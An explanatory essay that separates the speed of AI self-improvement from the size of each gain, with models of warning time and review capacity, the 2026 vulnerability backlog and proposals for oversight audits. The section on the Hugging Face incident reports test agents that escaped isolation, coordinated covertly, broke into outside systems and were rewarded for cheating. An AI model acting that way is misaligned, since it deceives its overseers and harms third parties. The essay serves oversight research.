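# Rate of progress versus size of gains as the danger in recursive AI improvement

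## What do rate and size mean when AI improves AI?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to develop more capable AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. In its full form, an AI system designs and builds its successor without human researchers. That has not happened yet, but the leading AI companies already use partial versions. These raise the question of whether the danger would come from capabilities rising very fast or from a single gain being very large. People who study AI risk have argued over versions of this question since at least 2008, often using one word for both speed and size. The difference matters for policy because a cap on monthly progress could fail where a rule that developers must stop and test at set levels of capability would work, and vice versa.

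### The loop

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide the building of a leading AI model into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, reading the results, deciding what to try next). By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. Claude also runs experiments, but people still choose most of the goals and decide which results to trust.

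In a typical turn of the loop, researchers pick a problem, such as a training method that wastes computation. AI agents write the code, run trials, drop what fails and report what worked. The company builds the successful changes into its next model. That model is better at coding and running experiments, so the researchers give it longer and vaguer tasks, and it does a larger share of the work on the following model.

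Each turn of the loop can bring the next model sooner or make it more capable. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists several forms that the feedback could take, including an example of each. AI could make pretraining (the long first stage of training, on huge amounts of data) more efficient, so that the next model arrives sooner, or it could improve pretraining so that the next model is more capable. Ord pictures progress as a staircase, where the "rise" is the gain per turn and the "run" is the time per turn, which he calls the generation time. The staircase gets steeper if the rise grows or the run shrinks.

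The usual summary figure for AI progress, doubling time, does not show whether capability gains come in many small steps or a few large ones. Ord points out that a loop that takes one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as a loop that takes two seconds and quadruples it.

### Five quantities and one identity

Capability here means what a model can do, as estimated by a stated measure such as an index of benchmark scores. *C*(*t*) is the capability of the best model that exists at time *t*. In debates about AI progress, people conflate at least five properties of this curve.

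The *level* is *C*(*t*), the absolute capability a system has reached. The *rate of progress*, or pace, is the capability gained per unit of calendar time, which is the slope of the curve. *Acceleration* is an increase in that slope, so progress can be very fast without accelerating. The *total gain* over a period is the level at the end minus the level at the start, however many models came out in between. The *step size* is the capability gap between one tested model and the next.

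Unlike the other measures, step size depends on when people test. If a developer trains four models in a row, each modestly more capable than the last, and tests only the fourth, the step is all four gains combined. Long gaps between tests can therefore produce large steps from smooth progress, without a *discontinuity*, which is a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted.

Two of the quantities are linked by an identity:

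step size = rate of progress × interval between tested models

If the rate varies during the interval, the identity uses the average rate. The identity is true by definition and predicts nothing, but changing one of its three terms requires changing at least one of the others. Much confusion comes from forgetting this.

An *old-pace month* is the amount of progress the field made in one month before AI contributed much to AI research, so the old rate is 1 old-pace month per calendar month. The following example compares three ways that a total gain of 24 old-pace months could arrive over time.

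| Course | Calendar time | Models that people test | Interval between tests | Rate (old-pace months per month) | Step size (old-pace months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 24 months | 8 | 3 months | 1 | 3 |
| Fast | 6 months | 8 | about 3 weeks | 4 | 3 |
| Single leap | 24 months | 1 | 24 months | 1 | 24 |

All three courses have the same total gain and end at the same level. The fast course differs from the steady one in its rate, which is four times as high, while each new model is exactly as far ahead of the last one as before. The single leap keeps the steady course's average rate and makes the step eight times as large. (The interval between tests changes in both cases. It has to, by the identity.)

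The single leap could happen in two ways. Capability might climb evenly for two years while nobody tests it, or research might make no progress for 23 months and then break through. The average rate is the same in both cases, and so is the step that testers face on the last day. More frequent testing could have divided the first leap into eight small steps, but not the second, because there were no intermediate models to test.

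The table also leaves out the case that seems most likely in practice. If the rate rises fourfold and testing stays at one model every three months, each step grows from 3 old-pace months to 12, even without a breakthrough. The only way to keep the steps from growing is to test a new model every three weeks. The size of a step also depends on who is testing. On the fast course, a company's own staff might keep up and see eight steps of 3 months, while outsiders who examine one model every six months would see a single step of 24.

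Whether gains are growing or shrinking can depend on the scale used to measure them. Anthropic reports the length of software tasks that its models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The figure was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The second year's gain is more than seven times the first year's in minutes (630 against 86), but smaller in doublings (3 against roughly 4.5). Ord raises the same problem with chess, where programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a given opponent.

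Old-pace months avoid the problem by measuring progress as the time it would have taken at a fixed past rate. But the unit doesn't show what a model can do. A regulator who knows that a new system is "up by 24 old-pace months" can't tell from that whether it can break into a power grid. The regulator would need a separate measure of the system's level of capability.

*Researcher speedup*, which is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it, can also be mistaken for the rate of progress. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even if the staff did work eight times as fast, models would not improve eight times as fast, because limited computing power delays experiments and human review delays new code.

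### How "slow" and "fast" came to mean two things

Ord recounts that the statistician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would be left far behind. His passage gives no timetable and leaves open whether the machines would improve by many small increments or a few enormous ones.

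Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, compared self-improving AI to compound interest in a 2008 online debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). If a bond's owner spends the interest each year, the total returns grow in a straight line, from $10 to $20 to $30. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the returns compound. Yudkowsky likened human researchers who improve computers to the first owner, because their own brains stay the same, and an AI that rewrites its own cognitive algorithms to the second, because its improvements help it make further ones. He did not believe anyone could solve equations for such a system, but he expected one of two outcomes. Either each improvement yields too little further improvement and the process dies out, or the process runs away, which he called "FOOM".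 He thought progress at a pace comfortable for humans would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

Yudkowsky called the runaway outcome a "hard takeoff", where *takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The phrase covered two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first was about speed. In the comments under his post *Hard takeoff*, he summed up the argument as the claim that an AI would miss the human timescale, by being either too slow to matter or too fast to follow. The second was that a few last changes to a mind's design could produce a sudden leap in ability. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which are close relatives with similar brains but very different abilities, weakly suggested this to him. He presented it as a reason to expect a hard takeoff separate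 from recursion. One of his commenters used the term in a third sense, for a takeoff that comes without warning, and objected that people might have years or decades of notice if the runaway phase began only once an AI could rewrite an AI textbook.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs only by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He classified them this way because the time available determines which responses are feasible. In his formula, the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how strongly the system resists improvement ("recalcitrance"). After a point he called "crossover", the system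 itself supplies most of the effort. The three classes don't specify whether progress comes in jumps, so a two-day takeoff could still be smooth when measured minute by minute.

The word "slow" took on a different meaning in 2018, when Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended what he called a slow takeoff. By this he meant that the world economy would complete a doubling within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Either would be very fast growth by ordinary standards. He argued that merely powerful AI would already have transformed the world before very powerful AI arrived. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his later description of AI as one more, faster step in a pattern of growth that has been speeding up for a very long time, with no break in the trend. The essay uses a clearer name for this view, "continuous, but fast",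 and defines a discontinuity as a sudden jump either in capability or in the rate at which capability changes. In the worked example, a field that switched overnight from the steady course to the fast one would have undergone a discontinuity in rate, although no model was ever more than 3 old-pace months ahead of its predecessor.

A smooth takeoff may reach human-level AI sooner than a sharp one. If AI is useful for research long before it reaches human level, it starts speeding up the research early. If the crucial ability arrives all at once, researchers don't have that help until then. The LessWrong writer Raemon therefore objects to the term "slow" in the post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. The blog essay *Davidson on takeoff speeds* makes the stronger claim that the "slow" curve is higher throughout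 when both are drawn on one graph. That holds only if AI research is equally hard in both worlds. "Faster" in this argument means an earlier date of arrival, which is distinct from both how long the takeoff lasts and how smooth it is.

Writers still use the terms inconsistently, despite the complaints. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, defines takeoff speed as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) to AI that could automate all of them. When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the matter in 2021, the introduction to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* used "soft" for progress without huge jumps and "hard" for a phase change, so the words described smoothness. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *AI takeoff* combines duration and smoothness, describing a hard takeoff as abrupt and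 lasting minutes, days or months.

Christiano's own forecasts treat a "fast" takeoff and a sudden jump in capability as different things, and he revised them in opposite directions. In a later comment, under the heading *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he raised his probability of a "fast" takeoff, by the economic-doubling test, from 30% to somewhere between 40% and 50%. In the same comment, he lowered his probability that AI capability would jump almost instantly from one level to another to under 10%.

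### Two theses about the danger

Once rate and size are distinguished, the disagreement about danger reduces to two claims about *oversight*, which is people's ability to understand, check and stop what AI systems and AI developers do.

The speed thesis is that a high rate of progress is what erodes control. People need time to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and put a fix in place, and much of this *response time* does not shrink when models improve faster. Ord worries that the loop may speed up capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, deliberation inside the company, or society's ability to understand and react. Anthropic also leans toward this view. It describes three futures, in which progress stalls, compounds with people still in charge of direction, or becomes fully recursive, and it worries more about the last two because they would move faster and leave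 less time to prepare. It thinks slowing the technology down, if that were possible, would probably be good.

According to the size thesis, the danger lies in how much AI changes between one inspection and the next, or in how capable it finally becomes. Ord raises the first version alongside his other worry, without ranking the two. He says that larger jumps per model release would take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful AI systems. On this view, the single leap is dangerous because nobody got to examine the seven models it skipped, even if it took two years. On the second version, a system that can overpower its overseers is dangerous once it exists, whether it took two years or six months to build, and whether it was the eighth model in a series or the first.

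These claims rank the three courses in the table differently. If the danger depends on speed, the fast course is the worst and the single leap is no worse than the steady course. If it depends on step size, the single leap is the worst, and the fast course is as safe as the steady one, provided the testers can handle a new model every three weeks. If it depends only on the level reached, all three end in equal danger. The corresponding remedies are to take more time, to add more tested models along the way, or to stop below some chosen level.

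Rate and size will rarely be this easy to separate at real companies. If a developer makes progress four times as fast but keeps its release schedule, each new model will also improve on the last by four times as much, so an accident there would be consistent with either being the danger. To tell which, we would have to look at what people do in the time between models, and at which parts of that work take weeks or months however good the tools are.

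## How does faster progress shorten warning and the time to correct mistakes?

The speed thesis concerns how people's response time compares with *warning time*, the interval between the first clear sign of a dangerous capability and its arrival. Faster progress shortens warning time but does not, by itself, shorten response time.

### The warning-time model

Suppose testers find that a new model can do part of something dangerous, such as breaking into a hospital network with an expert's help, and that doing it unaided is still some way off. Let *G* be that gap in old-pace months, *r* the rate of progress in old-pace months per calendar month, and *T* the response time in calendar months. At a constant rate,

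warning time = *G* / *r*

capability added during the response = *r* × *T*

The fix arrives before the danger if *G* / *r* is greater than *T*, or equivalently if *r* is below *G* / *T*.

Suppose the gap is 12 months of progress at the old pace, and the response takes 9 months. At the old pace, people get 12 months of warning and finish with 3 months left over. At 1.9 times that pace, a figure from one estimate of AI's effect so far, they get 6.3 months of warning and finish 2.7 months late. By then, capabilities have advanced by 17.1 months of old-pace progress, which is more than the 12-month gap. The margin disappears once progress is about 1.33 times as fast (12/9), a speedup of one third.

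The rate may also rise during the warning period. If it starts at the old pace and doubles every six months, the capability added after *t* months is (6 / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/6) − 1). Setting that equal to 12 gives a warning time of about 7.5 months.

| Course of progress | Warning time | Capability added in 9 months (old-pace months) | When the fix arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace throughout | 12 months | 9 | 3 months early |
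| 1.9 times the old pace throughout | 6.3 months | 17.1 | 2.7 months late |
| Old pace at first, doubling every six months | 7.5 months | 15.8 | 1.5 months late |

The accelerating course is the easiest to misjudge because the pace is still normal on the day of the first sign. Anyone who measures it then and extrapolates will expect a full year of warning. Spotting the sign earlier also helps less than it would at a constant rate. If testers caught it 24 old-pace months ahead instead of 12, their warning would double at a constant rate but rise only from 7.5 months to about 11.5 on the accelerating course.

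All this assumes that somebody sees the first sign when it appears. If a developer tests one model every three months, the sign may go unseen for up to three months. At 1.9 times the old pace, a three-month delay uses up 5.7 of the 12 months' worth of old-pace progress. The people who see the sign may also fail to understand it or lack the authority to act, in which case the warning period passes without a response.

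The model also assumes a fixed response time of nine months, which is illustrative rather than measured. In practice, people respond faster when they are alarmed or have enough staff, and more slowly when they have too much to do.

The gap between the first sign and the danger may be the weakest part of this warning-time model, because it means something only if people can place both on the same scale. Task length is one possible scale. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete now doubles roughly every four months, down from every seven. If some danger lay three doublings beyond today's models, the warning time would have shrunk from 21 months to 12. But nobody knows how many doublings separate a model that can find a software flaw from one that can black out a city, or whether task length is the right measure of that danger. People can therefore use the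 warning-time model to see how the margin changes with speed, but not to find out how large the margin is.

### Software flaws in 2026

Software security is a partial test of the model, because AI has sped up one side of a race there and people keep count of both sides. Researchers record publicly known flaws as CVEs in a shared catalogue. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for the year by November 13, 2026. A day later, another tracker counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI.

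In this setting the publication of a flaw is the first sign, and its use by attackers is the danger. The median time between the two fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, by VulnCheck's figures. Meanwhile the median time that organizations took to patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43, a finding of Verizon's annual report on data breaches that appears in Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*. Warning got shorter and response got longer. (Subtracting one median from the other would be a mistake, since they come from different datasets. Medians also hide the worst cases: the security firm CrowdStrike found that when working attack code was public, 88% of attacks began within 48 hours of its release.)

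The delay is easiest to follow in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to let selected organizations search important software with its Mythos model. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, and Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the results. On November 2 it had 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, more than half of them without outside review, and the maintainers had patched 629. The company names human review as the step that limits the rate. (A similar queue can form inside AI companies, when agents write code faster than staff can read it.)

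According to a copy of the dashboard archived by Openwall (2026), by late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. So the number of reported but unpatched flaws grew from 1,499 to 4,458 in a little over five months. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but new reports came in more than six times as fast as patches went out. At the average patching rate of those months, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

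Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck gives a harsher assessment in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counts only 217 fixes in the ledger, Anthropic's entry-by-entry list of findings, and says Anthropic added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes between early September and early November. His earlier article, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), had already found a discrepancy, with 421 fixes on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked his criticism against Anthropic's numbers and found it partly sound and partly a misreading. Even on Anthropic's more favorable total, about seven in eight reported flaws remained unpatched.

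Not all of those reports needed a patch. VulnCheck counts about 1,650 duplicates, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered some of its November totals after finding that many reports repeated others. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service described no vulnerability. Someone still had to read those 19 reports, so a large volume of reports slows the response to real flaws even when many of them are duplicates or describe no vulnerability.

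Attacks have not grown as fast as the backlog. In VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), the flaws with first evidence of real-world attacks came to 1.4% of the flaws published in the first half of 2026, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The share was still about 1.4% in mid-November. For flaws found with AI tools, it was 1.3%, or 14 out of 1,061. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's conclusion that AI had so far helped people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them.

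That is evidence against treating every unpatched flaw as a future disaster, since most never matter. Still, when the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays steady, there are more attacks. VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws for 2026 had reached 1,363 by mid-November. Google's researchers, whose count is much smaller, also saw a rise, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

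The case also supports the speed thesis less clearly than the backlog suggests. The backlog would keep growing even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, because today's models already find flaws faster than people fix them. That growth results from the level AI has reached. But a slower climb to that level would have given maintainers and security firms time to hire reviewers and change their procedures before the reports arrived.

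### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff saw early signs of a dangerous capability but did not recognize them until after the damage was done. The company was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, on systems that were supposed to have no internet access.

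OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents that were kept isolated on separate test problems got around that isolation, began leaving one another messages, and pooled their work. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to look for answers to the test. No person had directed them to attack anyone, and OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

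The first sign came on May 12, when an agent left a note for other agents during training. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access, but the leaders of the later security response did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, repaired the affected system and resumed testing.

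By July 9 the agents had reached outside systems. They continued until July 19, when another alert led staff to begin shutting down the tests. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in, and told the public on July 21.

68 days passed between the first sign and the decision to stop, and the last ten came after the first outside intrusion. Staff took nearly all of the response time to notice and understand what was happening. Once they understood it, they traced and disclosed it within two days. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

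Finding the causes took longer still. By August 26, when OpenAI published its technical report, the company had learned that training had sometimes rewarded agents for this kind of cheating. Fixing that means changing how it trains models, which takes longer than shutting down a test.

AI progress was not too fast for people to keep up with during those ten weeks, but speed matters for what could come next. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that in 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly misaligned as those in the incident but more capable could be able to take over the entire internet, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. In the model's terms, he treats the incident as the first sign and puts the warning time at 6 to 12 months. A response that took nine months would be three months late if the warning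 time were 6 months and three months early if it were 12.

Amodei presents the range as a worry, and it depends on his view that AI began advancing drastically faster around the summer of 2026. This worry is why he wants companies to slow capability gains until prevention catches up.

Repairs at OpenAI alone would not close the gap. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Once they do, the relevant response time is that of the slowest organization with something worth attacking.

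### Laws and regulators

Legislatures take longer to respond than security teams. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can need several years to act, while AI took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If "several" means three, a law that Congress starts on at the first sign of a danger arrives in time only if the danger is more than 36 months away at the old pace of progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the danger must be more than 68 months away, still measured at the old pace.

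"Several years" is Amodei's estimate, and he runs a company that such laws would regulate. He also grants that some of the delay is deliberate, because governments have serious powers and usually do well not to use them hastily. In 2023 and 2024, he argues, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have missed the important ones. Anthropic therefore at first backed laws that only made developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. This difficulty is known as the Collingridge dilemma. People often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. A legislature that waits for clear evidence can write a better law, but it loses some of its warning time.

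Although policymakers were more open in 2026, Amodei thought the early government actions were at least a year behind the technology. Careful testing also takes time. He notes that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory process, partly because regulators assume most candidates will fail. He wants that process to go faster, and he isn't predicting the same delay for AI rules. But he also wants governments to require testing of powerful AI models, as they do for airplanes. The faster AI progresses, the more of the warning time a months-long test would use up.

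Agencies that already have the legal power to act can do so much sooner. On June 10, 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a directive that gives federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, KIberblick reports. But the directive binds only federal agencies, and setting a deadline doesn't give them the staff to meet it.

### Can alarm shorten the response?

A response need not take nine months, since people act faster when they are frightened. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that Mythos could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. That prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By the time of Amodei's June essay, the administration had issued an executive order on AI. The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI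 to pause training. In the model, this both speeds the response and lowers the rate of progress, though only at one company.

Software firms also sped up their patching. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

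In the model, at 1.9 times the old pace, people would have to cut their response time from nine months to 6.3, a reduction of 30%. A determined company might well manage that. But if the pace kept doubling every six months, response times would have to halve every six months to match, and no institution described here has done anything like that.

People also need an event to alarm them, and that event may be the harm they wanted to prevent. At OpenAI, the signs in May and June didn't alarm anyone enough to stop the tests, but the break-ins did. Mythos caused alarm without a catastrophe, perhaps because its abilities jumped so visibly. If abilities improved quickly but smoothly, each step might frighten people less, and they would still take a long time to respond even as they got less warning.

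Fear can bring a decision forward by months, but it does less to speed up the work of reproducing a flaw, writing a patch, testing it and getting thousands of organizations to install it. Firms that own their code and pay their engineers have sped up a great deal, while the maintainers of open-source projects have fallen further behind. Some projects have changed their procedures. Since late October, for example, curl has taken reports of less serious flaws in public so that more people can help assess and fix them.

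Suppose that three of the nine months go to deciding on a fix and the other six to building, testing and installing it. If alarm made people decide instantly, the response would still take six months, which barely fits within the 6.3 months of warning at 1.9 times the old pace. At more than twice the old pace, the fix would be late again unless people also sped up those six months of work.

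## Can people oversee AI research that runs faster than they can review it?

During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff spent most of ten weeks just noticing and understanding what their agents were doing. A laboratory's staff have limited time for this work. When AI agents produce more code and experiments than the staff can read, some of it has to wait or go unread.

### A fixed supply of review hours

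Suppose a research team makes 100 changes a week to its code and training methods. A close review takes one hour, in which someone reads the change, works out what it does and checks that against what the team wanted. The team has 100 hours a week for reviewing, so it can review everything. Then AI agents raise output eightfold, to 800 changes a week, while the review hours stay at 100. (Merged code per engineer at Anthropic grew by about that much. The other numbers are invented.)

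Whether people can oversee the research depends on how many of the 800 changes need review. A renamed variable hardly needs a look, but a new way of rewarding a model during training needs to be checked.

| Share of changes that need close review | Review hours needed per week | Share of that need the team can meet | Speedup if no change skips a review it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 800 | 12.5% | none |
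| 50% | 400 | 25% | 2 times |
| 25% | 200 | 50% | 4 times |
| 12.5% | 100 | 100% | 8 times |
| 5% | 40 | 100% | 8 times |

The last column shows what happens if the team holds every change that needs close review until the review is done. If half the changes need close review, the team can pass 200 a week, 100 that it reviewed and 100 that didn't need close review, so the speedup falls from eightfold to twofold. More generally, a team that had just enough time to review everything before its output rose *k*-fold can keep up afterwards only if at most 1/*k* of the changes need close review.

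In practice the break-even share is lower than one in eight, because someone has to sort the changes. At three minutes each, sorting 800 changes takes 40 hours. That leaves 60 hours for close review, enough for 7.5% of them. Reviewers who have stopped writing code may also need longer for each review. If each review takes an hour and a half, 60 hours covers only 5% of the changes.

Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, that has already happened inside the company. The article calls this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. Anthropic already runs AI reviewers on every proposed change. They add a different kind of capacity from human review,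 since they can catch bugs without any person understanding the code.

### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem more generally. It counts oversight as achieved only when people use their understanding of the research to control it, for example by checking AI-written work for errors. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the research needs. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to provide it, including expertise, staff hours and monitoring tools. The *oversight gap* is the difference between oversight demand and the oversight people achieve.

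A team may review much less than it could. If half of the 800 changes need close review, the team in the example falls 300 hours short each week even when it uses all its review time. If staff facing a deadline spend only 20 hours reviewing, the shortfall grows to 380 hours, although the team's capacity hasn't changed.

Automation could help people keep up with the research. When agents write the code, researchers have more time to check it, though Chan and colleagues note that researchers might spend that time advancing capabilities instead. Agents also leave detailed logs and written reasoning, and a company can monitor them around the clock, which human employees would not accept. Better models may make fewer mistakes than people, which would reduce the need for oversight.

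Automating AI research could also widen the gap between how much work is produced and how much people can review. Agents produce more work per hour, and some of their errors may be hard for people to spot. Their results might rest on mathematics that no one on the staff knows. A company that needs fewer researchers may employ fewer, leaving fewer people to check the work, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that they need to find errors. Faster progress can also make people careless under time pressure. It raises the stakes of each decision to build the next model, because that model could bring a much larger jump in capability than it would today.

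Nobody knows which effects are winning, because companies have published little data on them. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and its consequences. These seven bear most directly on oversight:

| Metric | What a company would record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | How often its safeguards catch an AI system that testers told to sabotage research | Staged sabotage may not resemble the real thing |
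| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far AI shaped choices such as launching a training run, and who checked it | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Researcher time | Hours spent writing, directing agents and reviewing | Hours don't show how carefully someone read |
| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-made work, sorted by how closely people had reviewed it | People disagree about what counts as a defect |
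| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to undermine real research | A system may hide its attempts |
| Researcher headcount | The number, seniority and performance of researchers on each team | Headcount also changes for unrelated reasons |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do with and without human approval | Teams must keep the lists current |

The retrospectives come closest to measuring the gap. A company would take a random sample of AI-written changes and record who reviewed each one, what defects turned up and how long they took to surface. If defects become more common while the level of review stays the same, the work needs more checking than it used to. Retrospectives are also the most laborious metric, and Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start with permission lists, researcher time and the survey of high-stakes decisions. They think the metrics are most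 useful in combination. For example, more AI involvement in major decisions would be worrying mainly if defects were rising too.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that none of the metrics comes with a value at which a company should stop. They add that defect counts reveal a loss of oversight only after it has happened.

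### How much research Anthropic delegates

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Bodkin and colleagues report its finding that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the research and development work, and more than 90% is at the level of "collaborates" or higher.

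These words come from a scale of 0 to 5 in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), in which the research group broke AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one. At level 0 people don't use AI, and at level 1 it is an occasional convenience. The higher levels are:

- **Assists (2):** AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything.
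- **Collaborates (3):** AI does large chunks under close human direction, and a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together.
- **Leads (4):** AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.
- **Autonomous (5):** AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement.

If little of Anthropic's work is fully autonomous, people still closely direct about two thirds of it. But more than nine tenths of the work is now above "assists", the highest level whose definition requires a person to review everything. Staff may review more than the definitions require. Bodkin and colleagues point out that someone can supervise and approve work, as the "leads" level requires, without understanding it.

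The percentages are less reliable than they look. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective, and a company-wide share depends on how one weights debugging against choosing what to train next. The figures also measure only how much work is delegated. A laboratory could reach 26% at any pace of progress, whether its staff understand everything or almost nothing.

Some staff at AI companies say they understand less of their own work than they did. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These remarks show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

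### Testing whether anyone understands the work

Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to measure understanding directly. They build on a 2026 position paper by Lin and colleagues, which proposes a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", a level of understanding below which people still approve work but their approval no longer separates good work from bad. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a paper on how people supervise AI agents, describes what this could look like. A user keeps prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to details that need human judgment.

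The threshold is a hypothesis, and there may be no single threshold. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues that whether understanding is adequate depends on who has it, what it is about and what it is for. An engineer repairing a data pipeline and an executive approving a training run need to understand different things. The audits partly reflect this by setting different standards for different aspects of the work. Somebody on the team must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behavior and the process the team followed, but good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results is enough. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because often nobody in the industry can.

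Auditors, preferably outsiders with months of access to the company, would pick a piece of work, such as a change to a training recipe. The work might consist of hundreds of agent runs, but whoever directed it and accepted the results would be responsible for all of it. The auditors would study it without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice, similar to a thesis defense and lasting perhaps ninety minutes. Team members would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI to find and display material, but not to produce answers. They would also need to have understood the work when they approved it, so cramming before the meeting wouldn't count.

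The team passes, passes with conditions or fails. If it fails, the company must pause every release that depends on the work, including internal ones, until the team fills the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything. The company does not discipline individuals, because fear of punishment would encourage them to bluff.

The audits rely on sampling. If a fraction *f* of all contributions would fail, and auditors examine *n* of them at random, then

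chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a quarter of contributions fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% fail, 17 audits give only a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90. These figures assume that auditors recognize a failure when they see one.

The formula does not include the total number of contributions, so a laboratory that speeds up eightfold needs no more audits to find out that understanding is declining, whereas close review of every change takes eight times the hours. But the audits would not catch every piece of work that nobody understands. At a 5% failure rate, a laboratory making 200 contributions a quarter produces 10 such pieces, and one making 1,600 produces 80. As with quarterly tests of models, a faster laboratory also makes more progress between one audit result and the next.

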